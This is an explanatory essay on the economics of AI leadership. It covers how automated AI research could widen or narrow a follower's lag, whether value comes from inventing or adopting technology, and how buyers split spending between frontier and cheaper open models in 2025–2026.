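Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Whitfill and Wu put it into a standard formula for research effort *F*, where *K* is research compute, *L* is research labour and *γ* is the weight on compute:

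$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma) L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

If compute stays fixed and the two inputs have equal weight, the formula gives these results:

| Increase in research labour | Research effort, *σ* = 2.58 | Research effort, *σ* = 0.5 | Research effort, *σ* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.6 times | 1.8 times | No change |
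| 100 times | 35 times | 2 times | No change |
| 1,000 times | 330 times | 2 times | No change |

When *σ* is below 1, adding labour can raise research effort only up to a ceiling. A runaway loop is then possible only if each discovery makes the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu think this is unlikely, because if it were true, human researchers could have started such a loop without AI.

They estimated *σ* from what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek spent between 2014 and 2024, and got two contradictory answers. The first, 2.58, means that labour can easily replace compute. The second was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour can't replace compute at all.

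The two estimates differ in what they count as compute. The first counts operations, which became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay while the companies spent a growing share of their money on them. Buyers shift their spending this way when a cheap input can replace an expensive one.

The second estimate counts experiments at close to the scale of the largest models. Those models grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than researchers' pay. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as buyers do when they have no substitute. Better methods make each experiment cheaper, but they raise the effective size of the largest models by the same factor, so a company can afford no more near-frontier experiments than before.

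Neither estimate deserves much weight. They rest on 27 observations, one for each company and year, and nobody outside the companies knows their research compute. A press report put OpenAI's research compute in 2024 at a third of its training compute, and Whitfill and Wu applied this ratio to every company in every year. This assumption sets the number of near-frontier experiments, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The ratio also conflicts with Epoch AI's finding that AI companies use most of their compute for experiments.

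*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* approaches the problem with a thought experiment about three companies that have the same total compute:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality | Median at a leading company | Typical of a leading company | The world's best |

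AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 200,000 AI researchers that each work 50 times as fast as a person, the same figures as in *AI 2027*. Most people would expect SlowCorp, which has fewer and slower researchers than NormalCorp, to achieve very little in its week. The author thinks NormalCorp could do the same work in a tenth of its year or less. If having fewer and slower researchers holds a company back that much, having more and faster ones should help by a similar factor. The author's best guess is that AutomatedCorp would improve its algorithms about 20 times as fast as NormalCorp.

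A commenter replied that near-frontier experiments are the bottleneck, as in Whitfill and Wu's second estimate. Researchers probably couldn't have invented reasoning models by experimenting on models as weak as GPT-2, however many experiments they ran. The author answered that an automated company could aim for a smaller model. Using 1,000 times less training compute would lose it a little over four years of progress in algorithms, but it could run far more experiments at close to full scale. At 20 times the normal speed, it would make up four years in about ten weeks.

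If the number of experiments a developer runs near the size of its own largest models determines how fast its methods improve, a follower whose models are a tenth the size of the leader's could run as many with a tenth of the compute. It would improve its methods as quickly as the leader, at least for models of its own size.

### What automation gives each side

The leader's clearest advantage is having more chips on which to run automated researchers. A company with ten times the chips can run ten times as many copies of a model. Forethought estimated in 2025 that the computing power used to train a leading model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and expected this number to rise to millions within a few years.

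Running more copies of an AI researcher doesn't speed up research in proportion. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes that four times the research compute only doubles the pace. Even so, a follower with an equally good AI researcher but a tenth of the leader's research compute would advance at about a third of the leader's pace. If it learned nothing from the leader, its lag would grow by about eight months a year. The lag can stay constant, as it does in the simplest example, only if followers keep getting most of their methods from others.

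Automating AI research could make it harder for followers to catch up. Methods now spread partly through employees who change jobs, and this would happen less if AI systems did more of the research. The leader can also use its best model internally before anyone else can buy it. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where participants confirmed that companies often do this. An employee of one leading company had used internal tools to create about a thousand new reinforcement learning environments, far more than he could have built himself. Faster research could also widen the gap between internal and public systems, so followers would be copying more outdated models.

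Amodei concluded in 2025 that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". That holds only if the leader keeps its methods secret. Automated hacking might help followers steal them, in which case faster AI progress would shorten the lag.

Bottlenecks also help the follower, because they hold back whoever is moving fastest. Forethought points out that each new generation of models may need months of training. However quickly a leader came up with new ideas, it would still have to wait for each training run to finish, so it couldn't get many generations ahead in six months. Companies could, however, shorten their runs by using some of their efficiency gains to train faster. In Forethought's example, a 30-fold gain in efficiency lets a developer train three times as fast and still use ten times as much effective compute.

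The leader's progress may also accelerate mainly in a few areas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes the ability to improve AI systems from the broader abilities that customers pay for. AI might become very good at raising scores that a computer can check but remain much weaker at everything else. The leader would then pull far ahead in AI research, but its lead in other work would change much less.

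### A follower that learns from the leader

The more a follower learns from the leader, the more it loses when the leader stops. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, builds this into a model of two rival countries. The follower's speed is

$$a + \delta G$$

where *a* is the follower's own research, *G* is its capability gap with the leader and *δ* is the share of that gap it closes each month by learning from the leader. A large gap leaves plenty to learn and a small one leaves little.

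Gan takes two figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The follower is six months behind, and it would take 12 months to catch a leader that stopped completely. In the simplest version of the model, these figures imply that the follower owes about 80% of its progress to the leader. Before the halt it makes one month of progress a month, of which 0.8 comes from the leader and 0.2 from its own work. Once the leader stops, the gap closes more and more slowly:

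| Months since the leader stopped | Remaining gap, in months of progress |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 1.9 |
| 9 | 0.7 |
| 12 | 0 |

The time to catch up is

$$T = \frac{1}{\delta} \ln\left(1 + \frac{\delta G}{a}\right)$$

which is always longer than the original lag if the follower learns anything from the leader. In Gan's fuller version, where AI also speeds up research, the follower closes 10.6% of the gap each month and starts with 81% of its progress coming from the leader.

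A leader that slows down can stay ahead indefinitely if it still moves at least as fast as the follower's own research, which is about a fifth of the normal pace in this example. At half the normal pace, its lead would settle at a little over two months of progress. In the fuller model, the leader can stay ahead with less than 1% of its compute on capability research, compared with 50% at full speed, but the follower ends up so close behind that the leader has almost no time to react.

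Under the same equation, if the leader becomes ten times faster and the follower's own research never speeds up, the gap stops growing at about 74 months of progress, and the lag settles at 7.4 months. In the opening example, a follower that never sped up fell behind without limit. Gan's follower doesn't, because a larger gap gives it more to learn, and it ends up absorbing almost ten months' worth of the leader's progress every month. It is hard to believe that any developer could do this without much more compute and automated researchers of its own. The equation is more plausible for small gaps, like today's, than for a gap of six years.

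Gan's fuller model also replaces the sudden tenfold jump with a gradual acceleration. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to get from a system that automates machine-learning engineering to one that beats the best human scientists in every field. It covers the first half of that distance in about 15 months and the second half in about three. If a follower stayed exactly six months behind on the same path, the gap would grow from about 6% of the whole distance at the start to about 71% when the leader finished.

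The 80% figure is derived from two judgments by the AI Futures Project, not measured, and Gan calls the numbers illustrative. If the catch-up time stayed at 12 months, a lead of four months instead of six would imply that 94% of the follower's progress comes from the leader, and a lead of eight months would imply 58%. If the true share is lower than Gan assumes, the follower would catch up with a paused leader sooner. A follower that was six months behind, had the leader's compute and learned nothing from the leader would catch up in 4.4 months.

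In the model, a pause also becomes harder to sustain over time if both countries keep installing chips while the capability gap stays fixed. A follower that secretly restarts at the beginning of the pause needs 12 months to catch up. If it restarts after a year, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7. As this time shrinks, the countries need closer monitoring to discourage cheating, until the burden of monitoring outweighs the benefit of the agreement. In Gan's main example, this happens after about 19 months, although that date depends on invented values for what each country has at stake.

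Export controls mainly reduce *a*, while secrecy reduces *δ*. When the catch-up time is twice the lag, a 10% cut in either adds about 0.6 months. Halving *δ* in the fuller model would add almost three months. This suggests that a leader planning to slow down has as much reason to protect its methods as to restrict its rivals' chips.

### How much research AI does now

The most direct figures come from an index Anthropic published in September 2026, which measures how much of its own AI research and development Claude performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement (level 0) to fully autonomous work (level 5). At level 4, the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Over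 90% of the work was at or above level 3, at which AI does large parts of a task under close direction. None of it reached level 5.

Anthropic based the ratings on internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges two weaknesses, the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate work that AI produced. No other company has published a comparable figure, so nobody can say whether Anthropic's followers are six months or two years behind on this measure.

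If the 26% of the work that Claude leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would be only about 35% faster. Claude also speeds up work that it doesn't lead, so the actual speed-up could be larger. But to go ten times faster, a company would have to eliminate 90% of the time its research takes. The work that AI can't accelerate soon limits the overall speed, which engineers call Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has already reached this limit, because people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

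AI models' scores on tests of research skill have risen quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly reached the maximum score 15 months later. But reproducing a result is much easier than deciding which experiment is worth running. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing benchmarks mostly test software engineering and provide little evidence of how well AI generates and ranks research ideas.

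If automation had already made progress much faster, general capability scores should be rising more steeply. If the frontier's pace doubled and stayed there, scores would rise by about 28 ECI points a year, twice Epoch AI's average since September 2024. A change in the last few months might not show up in that average. Todd looked for one in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and concluded that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration. He also notes that Epoch AI dates the current, faster trend to early 2024, well before Claude led any significant share of Anthropic's research.

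The best attempt to test the feedback loop itself is *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists and researchers, including Whitfill and Wu. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if it continues without growth in staff or compute. This requires a 1% improvement in methods to raise the rate of further discoveries by more than 1%. Better methods affect that rate directly, by making the next discovery easier or harder, and indirectly, by producing more capable AI. Full automation doesn't guarantee that the total effect exceeds 1%, because the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than AI's ability to find them.

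*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calculates that the loop in which better AI speeds up AI research would sustain itself if each extra ECI point made that research at least 15% more productive. From the productivity gains that AI engineers report, the paper estimates that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since the first coding agents appeared. Over five points, which the frontier gains in about four months, that compounds to 54%, well short of the doubling needed. But the paper finds that the gain per point has been rising and doesn't rule out that it will cross the threshold soon.

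The 9% is a rough estimate based on engineers' reports of their own productivity, which can mislead. Toner and colleagues mention a study in which AI tools slowed developers down, but they also quote a leading researcher at their workshop who said a model could do well-chosen tasks in 30 minutes that would have taken him hours. Experts at the workshop disagreed about whether progress would accelerate or level off. Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the disagreement, because the two sides start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

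Outsiders who track only the public lag would notice a speed-up late. Toner and colleagues warn that a large acceleration could happen inside a company with few visible effects until the resulting systems came into use. Chan and colleagues therefore want companies to report what happens before a release, such as how researchers divide their time and how much of the research budget goes to computing instead of staff. They suggest companies could give the most sensitive figures to governments in confidence.

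## Does economic value come from inventing a technology or from adopting it?

Most of a technology's economic value comes from adopting it, and inventors keep very little of that value. The historical evidence for both claims is fairly good. People often confuse them with a third claim, that national power also goes to whoever adopts a technology best, but the evidence for that is weaker.

Different groups can create value with a technology, receive that value, and gain power from the technology. For example, if a company invents a better engine and factories all over the world install it, most of the value arises in the factories, and their customers get most of it through lower prices. Power may go to the country with the most factories, or to the country that first puts the engine in a warship. Similarly, a lead of a few months in AI could be worth much more to a country's army than to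 its economy, where it might matter little.

### Ding's theory of national power

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that adoption decides which countries rise. He writes about general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which he told The Wire China could transform countless sectors of the economy. These technologies keep improving for a long time, have many uses and work well with other inventions. In Ding's view, the country that spreads such a technology fastest through its whole economy gains the most from it, wherever it was invented.

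The older leading-sector theory says that a country rises by dominating a few fast-growing new industries and collecting near-monopoly profits. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* compares the contest to a sprint under this theory and a marathon under Ding's. A government that believes in leading sectors will fund elite research and stop inventions from leaking abroad, while one that agrees with Ding will train large numbers of ordinary engineers.

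Ding tests the theories on three industrial revolutions. Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a set of reviews with a reply from Ding, describe the cases:

| Period | Leading sectors | What Ding emphasises instead |
|---|---|---|
| First industrial revolution | Textiles and steam engines in Britain | Britain spread machinery through many industries |
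| Second industrial revolution | Chemicals in Germany | The United States spread machine tools and interchangeable parts |
| Computing | Consumer electronics in Japan | The United States spread computers through more of its economy, and faster |

Both theories predict Britain's success, so the first case mainly shows how adoption worked. Britain had many mechanics and engineers, some of whom attended night lectures at mechanics' institutes. Its trade associations put these mechanics and engineers in touch with scientists and entrepreneurs.

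The theories differ on the second case. Germany had the top chemists, but American companies applied basic chemical processes across many industries, and the United States became the leading economy. In the third case, leading-sector theory implies that Japan should have overtaken the United States, but it didn't, and American productivity surged in the 1990s.

### Why electricity took decades to pay off

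In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) looked for an explanation in the history of electric power. Light bulbs were available by 1879, and London and New York had generating stations by 1881. But in 1900 only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*.

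Factories were slow to benefit from electricity because their owners had built them around steam. According to History News Network, a single large engine drove every machine through belts that all ran at the same speed, so the machines had to stand close to it, often on several floors. Replacing the steam engine with one big electric motor changed little. Owners gained more by giving each machine its own motor, which let them arrange the machines in the order of the work and put up lighter buildings.

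To benefit from electricity, manufacturers needed new factories and managers who knew how to run them. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found that productivity growth in American manufacturing accelerated markedly only after the First World War, nearly 40 years after the first generating stations opened. Electrified factories saved on buildings and equipment and raised output per worker in many industries.

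Some economists doubted that computers would follow the same path. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution* defends the comparison with further evidence, and the American boom of the 1990s fits it. But two technologies provide little evidence for predicting how long a third will take. David's history does establish that an invention can exist for decades before anyone reorganises work to make good use of it.

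### How adoption separates rich countries from poor ones

In *Technology and Productivity Dynamics*, the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri compare the adoption of 25 technologies from the past 200 years across 150 countries. For each technology, they estimate the adoption lag, which is the time between its invention and its arrival in a country. An AI developer's lag is different because the developer has to build the technology itself. They also estimate the intensity of use, which is how much of the technology a country ends up using, after allowing for its income.

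Direct records of a technology's arrival are often missing, so they infer the date from the shape of the growth curve. In their model, the part of the curve that reveals the adoption lag rises in proportion to

$$\ln(t - \tau - D)$$

where *t* is the current year, *τ* is the year of invention and *D* is the adoption lag. If a technology arrived five years ago, two more years raise this term by ln(7/5), or 0.34. If it arrived 50 years ago, two more years raise it by only ln(52/50), or 0.04. Steep growth is therefore a sign of recent arrival. The long-run height of the curve gives the intensity of use.

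*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) found that the adoption lags of rich and poor countries have converged over two centuries, while the intensity with which they use technologies has diverged. Differences in lags explain a significant part of the growth in the income gap in the nineteenth century, and differences in intensity explain its growth in the twentieth. An earlier version of the paper attributed 80% of the income divergence since 1820 to these two changes combined. Another study by Comin and Mestieri, of 15 technologies in 166 countries, found that intensity of use accounts for about 40% of the variation in income per person.

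These percentages depend on a model of how technology affects growth. Heavy use of technology may also result partly from something deeper, such as good institutions, that would raise incomes in other ways too. And the studies compare rich countries with poor ones, so they are weak evidence about two powers that both use a technology heavily. Still, if the twentieth-century pattern holds for AI, how much a country uses AI will matter more than whether it gets it a few months late.

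### How much inventors keep

The economist William Nordhaus found that inventors rarely collect most of a technology's value by charging adopters a high price. According to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*, he estimated that innovators in American business outside farming have kept about 2.2% of the total surplus from their innovations since the Second World War. The surplus is what an innovation is worth to society beyond what it costs.

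Nordhaus's figure combines the share that innovators keep at first, about 7%, with the speed at which competition erodes it. If a new method cuts the cost of a product by $1 and the price falls by 93 cents, the innovator's share is 7%. Later, competitors copy the method and the price falls further. A simple formula shows how the two numbers fit together:

$$\text{share over the innovation's lifetime} = a \times \frac{\rho}{\rho + \lambda}$$

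Here *a* is the initial share, *λ* is the yearly rate at which it shrinks, and *ρ* is the rate at which people discount future benefits. With *a* at 7%, *ρ* at 9% and *λ* at 20%, the result is 2.2%.

By the same arithmetic, a developer with a short lead captures little of a technology's value. Suppose an AI ability is worth the same amount every year from now on, and its developer keeps half of that value for the six months until followers match it, and nothing afterwards. At a 9% discount rate, the developer again gets 2.2% of the total. Even if it kept all the value for those six months, it would get only 4.4%.

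A small share can still be a lot of money. If AI added $3 trillion a year to the world economy, 2.2% of that would be $66 billion. Developers also release new models often, so a company that stays ahead can collect its share on each improvement. Nordhaus's figure is also an average for a whole economy over half a century, and some innovators kept a far larger share than others.

Nordhaus's main warning was for investors, because a technology can be as valuable as they hope while most of the value goes to other people. He imagined that, after 1995, productivity in the internet and computer industries, which made up 5% of the economy, grew 15% a year instead of 5%. If those companies kept 90% of the resulting surplus, their value would rise by $6 trillion, close to the actual increase between 1995 and 2000. If they kept only 2.2%, the rise would be proportionally smaller, at about $150 billion.

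### Two arguments about AI

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this history to AI. Narayanan expects AI to be as transformative as electricity or the internet, according to Prospect, but he and Kapoor argue that its effects will arrive slowly, because new methods must first become useful products and then people and organisations must change how they work.

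Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish invention (new methods), innovation (products based on those methods), adoption (one person's or company's decision to use a product) and diffusion (the wider spread of its use). Narayanan gives an example of each stage in *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation of the same argument. Large language models are an invention, an AI code editor is a product, and individuals who make simple apps with AI are early adopters. Extreme personalisation, a later stage, would require people to adapt to what AI makes possible.

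Almost every measurement of the lag covers only invention. Narayanan warns that testing a model doesn't show whether products based on it are useful. A company whose model is six months behind could therefore have the better product, and a country that is behind in both models and products could still have more companies using AI well.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, also expect most of the value to come from wide use, but they expect it to arrive much faster. They think that automating work throughout the economy could eventually raise growth to ten or more times today's rate. They disagree with Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who see scientific research as central to AI's benefits. Erdil and Barnett accept that automating all research and nothing else would add at least a few percentage points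 to yearly growth, but they don't think research would be AI's most valuable use.

Erdil and Barnett's main evidence is American growth. From 1988 to 2022, labour productivity rose about 1.9% a year. In official statistics, research by private companies accounts for 0.2 percentage points of that, and they add another 0.2 for public research, so research explains only about a fifth of the total. About half came from capital deepening, which means giving workers more equipment. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so automating ordinary work offers a much larger saving.

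The figure of one-fifth is probably too low. Companies buy more equipment partly because research has made it worth buying, but in growth accounting the resulting growth is counted as capital's contribution. In standard growth theory, when labour's share of income is 0.6, each percentage point of growth from better methods eventually raises output per worker by 1/0.6, or 1.7 points, because the economy also accumulates more capital. Research then contributes about 0.7 points, or 35% of labour productivity growth. This is still less than half, so Erdil and Barnett's conclusion holds, at least for what economic statistics record. They leave out some of the value of research, since a cure for a common cancer would be worth far more to patients than it added to output.

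Erdil and Barnett also expect AI to automate many ordinary jobs before it fully automates research. They went through 14 tasks that medical scientists perform and judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for six, including only one of the five most important. The others require things like handling samples, running equipment and directing long studies. This argument is good for laboratory science but less convincing for AI research, which takes place almost entirely on computers. By Anthropic's own count, Claude already leads a quarter of the work there.

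### Is the history strong enough?

Ding's theory rests on few cases, and he already knew their outcomes. The political scientist Daniel Drezner objects that the theory is of little use unless people can recognise a general-purpose technology in advance. Ding replies that researchers have begun to do this with patents, by counting how many fields use the vocabulary of a new technology. He also has a statistical chapter that covers many more countries, but as Drezner and colleagues describe it, the chapter deals with software engineering skills and the spread of computers. It can support the link between skills and adoption, but it doesn't show that adoption makes a country powerful.

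Japan is the most important case because it led new industries and still didn't overtake the United States. David Kang, one of the reviewers, gives the simpler explanation that Japan had too few people. He puts its population in the 1990s at about a third of America's. Ding's estimate of about half is closer, but even then Japan would have needed twice America's income per person to match the size of the American economy.

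Ding answers that Japan's challenge was real, since in the early 1990s its income per person reached about 85% of the American level and its total output 71%. These figures are inconsistent, because with half the population and 85% of the income per person, Japan's output would have been about 43% of America's. The 71% probably reflects the strength of the yen, and at 43% Japan was never close to overtaking the United States. Population therefore explains the outcome at least as well as computers do. But it doesn't explain why Japanese productivity also stopped catching up, and Ding's account is more useful there. Kang blames a reluctance to reform the economy, which could have slowed the spread of computers.

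Invention and adoption are also hard to separate. Wei and Solingen, two other reviewers, suggest that countries with early monopolies may also be better at spreading the technology. Britain led in both inventing and using steam engines, and American companies invented much of the computing technology that American businesses adopted. The inventor and the best adopter were different countries only in German chemistry and Japanese electronics, and Japan's small population makes it a poor test. Wei and Solingen still think the Japanese case supports Ding's argument, because Japan's lead in new industries didn't result in wide adoption at home.

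AI may not settle the argument either. Ding thinks the United States is better placed than China to spread AI skills through its economy, and American companies also have the best models. If the United States stays ahead, that outcome will fit both theories. A clear test would require one country to keep the best models while the other made more productive use of slightly older ones.

Drezner also complains that Ding offers governments little to do, because few politicians will wait decades for results. Ding points to investing in technical training and avoiding mistakes such as turning away Chinese students who would add to America's supply of AI engineers. He thinks American policymakers worry too much about inventions leaking to China. One reason may be that protecting a leading industry brings large benefits to a few companies, which will lobby for it, while the benefits of wide adoption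 are spread thinly over everyone.

### Could AI break the pattern?

People had to redesign factories around electric motors, but an AI system might do the equivalent work itself. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI could drive its own adoption by replacing workers. An agent that can use a company's existing software as an employee would needs no new building, and it could write the programs that connect it to the company's other systems. The delay between invention and benefit could then be much shorter, which would make a lead more valuable. A six-month lead is about 1% of the 40 years that electricity took, but a quarter of a two-year adoption period.

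This would also weaken Ding's explanation of why some countries adopt faster. If AI did the engineering, a large supply of human engineers would matter less, and the number of chips for running AI workers would matter more. The United States has the best models and far more computing power than China, so it could probably also run the most AI workers.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people are the slow part of adopting a technology. UMass Amherst's *AI as Normal Technology with Arvind Narayanan* summarises their framework as implying slow change even from advanced AI. A hospital or a bank has to decide what an agent may do and who is responsible for its mistakes, and a more capable agent can't make those decisions for it. The argument is strongest where mistakes have serious consequences and weakest for new companies that can organise around AI from the start. Those companies could take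 business from slower rivals, so adoption might be quick even if most existing organisations barely changed.

A leader might also refuse to sell its best system. The makers of steam engines and dynamos had to find buyers, because they couldn't run every factory themselves. An AI developer can use its model itself, for example to design drugs or write software, and sell the results. It would then be both inventor and adopter, and its share of the value could be far above Nordhaus's 2.2%.

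A developer can keep a larger share of a model's value without creating more value. Suppose wide use of a model is worth $100 billion and the developer keeps 2.2%, or $2.2 billion. If it instead restricts the model to uses worth $10 billion and keeps 22%, it earns the same amount, and everyone else loses $90 billion. A single company also lacks the customers, equipment and knowledge of a whole economy, and its refusal to sell access matters only until a follower offers something similar.

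A government could try to get the benefits of both invention and adoption by allowing sales at home and blocking them abroad. Wei and Solingen point out that dependence on foreign platforms can become a bottleneck for countries that adopt them. Open-weight models reduce that risk, because nobody can withdraw a model that a company has downloaded. If Ding is right, a country that used such models widely would lose little by being a few months behind.

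A technology can bring military power before it spreads through the economy. The United States gained such power from having the only atomic bombs between 1945 and 1949, before anyone had built a commercial nuclear power station. A small group with a superior model for finding software flaws could break into a rival's networks while most companies still used AI only to draft emails. Armed forces also have to adopt a technology, by training people and changing their plans, but they can do so without changing the rest of the economy. Ding's theory concerns economic power, so such cases don't refute it, but they limit how far a government can use it to judge the value of a lead.

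Research could give a leader a similar advantage. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D* describes an "intelligence explosion followed by an industrial explosion", in which AI first improves itself and then transforms the economy. In that case, a company could gain a great deal from automated research before most businesses had adopted AI. Erdil and Barnett think this is unlikely, because the research would soon run short of chips for experiments. Even if they are wrong, most of the economic value could still come from broad automation, though the company that automated research first would have more say over who got to use the results.

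## What does being months behind cost in today's market?

An AI developer that is a few months behind loses a lot of revenue. Most businesses that use AI lose much less by being a few months behind, because they usually need far longer than that to turn a new AI ability into extra output.

### What the leaders earn

OpenAI and Anthropic each have annual revenue of more than $60 billion, according to press reports from the summer and autumn of 2026. These figures are unaudited run rates, which scale up revenue from a short recent period to a full year. Reuters reported in August, citing one unnamed source, that Anthropic's run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Axios reported in late September, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's was nearly $70 billion.

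The figure for OpenAI needs particular caution because The Business Times had reported a run rate of just over $40 billion on 13 August, so revenue would have had to grow by up to three-quarters in under seven weeks. The two figures may not include the same things. But even the lower one is about twice the $20 billion that OpenAI's finance chief gave for 2025, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026).

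Revenue on this scale shows that customers value the leading models, but it doesn't show that a lead earns back its cost. In April, Epoch AI named research costs as the main reason AI companies weren't yet profitable, and a leader has to keep paying those costs to stay ahead.

### Why buyers pay more for the best models

Some of the best data on what buyers choose comes from routing services. A company connects its software to such a service once and can then send each request to any of hundreds of models. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) covers one of them. In July, Anthropic took 65% of the money spent through Vercel's service while handling 30% of the tokens. An Anthropic token cost 4.4 times as much as the average token from everyone else. In coding, the largest use, DeepSeek handled nearly a third of the tokens, while Anthropic collected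 more than four-fifths of the money. (Vercel values every request at list price, so discounts don't show.)

A model's mistakes can easily cost more than its tokens. In October a million input tokens cost $4 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and as little as 15 cents with DeepSeek, according to Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026). Suppose a programming task uses a million tokens, and Opus fails at one task in ten and DeepSeek's model at one in five. Opus then prevents one failure in every ten tasks for an extra $3.85 a task, so it is cheaper whenever a failure costs more than $38.50. An hour of an engineer's time often costs more than that. If the task is sorting customer emails, a mistake may cost a few cents, and DeepSeek is the better buy.

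Habit and caution also favour the leaders. Eastwood, in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, reports the views of the MIT economist Frank Nagle. Companies build prompts, tests and other software around one model, so switching costs them money at first even if it saves money later. Some also have regulatory or security concerns about open models, especially Chinese ones. Nagle thinks other worries are mistaken, such as the belief that using an open model makes private data public. A company can keep its data on its own servers by running the open model there.

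It is hard to say how much of the premium comes from habit. Switching models on Vercel's service takes one line of code, and three-quarters of its larger customers changed at least a tenth of their mix of models between June and July. Anthropic still kept its share of spending, which suggests that these customers pay for quality. But people who sign up for a routing service probably find switching easier than most customers do, and anyone who switches still has to retest everything they built around the old model.

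For a lot of work, buyers don't pay the premium. *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?* (Tunguz, 2026) examines OpenRouter, another routing service. In one week of August, the six models that handled about 80% of the tokens in its sample scored 77% as high as the best model on the Artificial Analysis index. They cost $0.50 per million tokens on average, compared with $20 for Claude Fable 5. Tunguz, an investor, thinks the best model is worth its price for designing software and its security, while the start-ups he backs increasingly run their finished products on smaller or open models.

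### Why cheaper models had so little of the market

In 2025, most buyers stayed with expensive models even when a cheaper one had better test scores. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, matched daily usage and prices on OpenRouter from May to September 2025 with benchmark scores. Open models cost an average of $0.23 per million tokens, compared with $1.86 for closed models, and scored about 90% as high on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Yet open models handled only 21% of the tokens and earned 4% of the revenue.

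The difference remained after Nagle and Yue allowed for price and benchmark scores. In most versions of their analysis, an open model got 63% to 88% less use than a comparable closed one. For example, Alibaba's Qwen 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on science and coding questions at less than a tenth of the price, but GPT-4.1 had far more users.

Nagle and Yue then calculated what buyers could have saved. For each week and each closed model, they looked for an open model that was cheaper and better on a given benchmark, and assumed all the closed model's use moved to it. This would have cut spending by 57% to 80%, depending on the benchmark and on which open model they chose when several qualified. Applying the middle value, 70.6%, to an estimated $35.1 billion market gives $24.8 billion of possible savings in 2025.

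That estimate is probably too high, because it leaves out the cost of switching and because buyers could have made some of the savings by moving to cheaper closed models. It also assumes that OpenRouter, with less than 1% of the market, is typical of the rest. Nagle and Yue argue that OpenRouter's customers are more open to cheap models than most, which would push the estimate down.

The choice of benchmarks is a bigger problem, because all four were public, and followers tend to do better on public tests than on long or unfamiliar work. The coding benchmark consisted of competition puzzles, which are a poor measure of how well a model repairs a large program. Anthropic, whose models' strength was coding, earned 62% of the revenue among OpenRouter's ten largest developers in one September week. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* argues that many of the leading models' advantages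 "feel totally unmeasured on public benchmarks". Some of the $24.8 billion is therefore the price of quality that Nagle and Yue's benchmarks didn't measure.

### What followers have won since

Since then, followers' share of use has grown much more than their share of spending. According to 华尔街见闻's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*, American companies sent about 58% of their OpenRouter tokens to Chinese models in July 2026, whereas Chinese models had less than 10% of use in early 2025. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ pazarında Çin rüzgarı sürüyor* puts Chinese models' share of all OpenRouter traffic at about two-thirds by the start of December.

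| Service and period | Followers counted | Share of use | Share of spending | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, May to September 2025 | Open models | 21% of tokens | 4% | Nagle and Yue |
| Vercel, April 2026 | Open-weight models | 11% of tokens | Under 4% | Vercel |
| Vercel, June 2026 | Open-weight models | 29% of tokens | Under 4% | Vercel |
| Vercel, July 2026 | Open-weight models | 36% of tokens | 8.6% | Vercel |
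| OpenRouter, 5 to 11 October 2026 | Chinese models | 48% of requests | Not reported | Dong-A Ilbo |
| OpenRouter, around 1 December 2026 | Chinese models | About 67% of traffic | Not reported | DonanımHaber |

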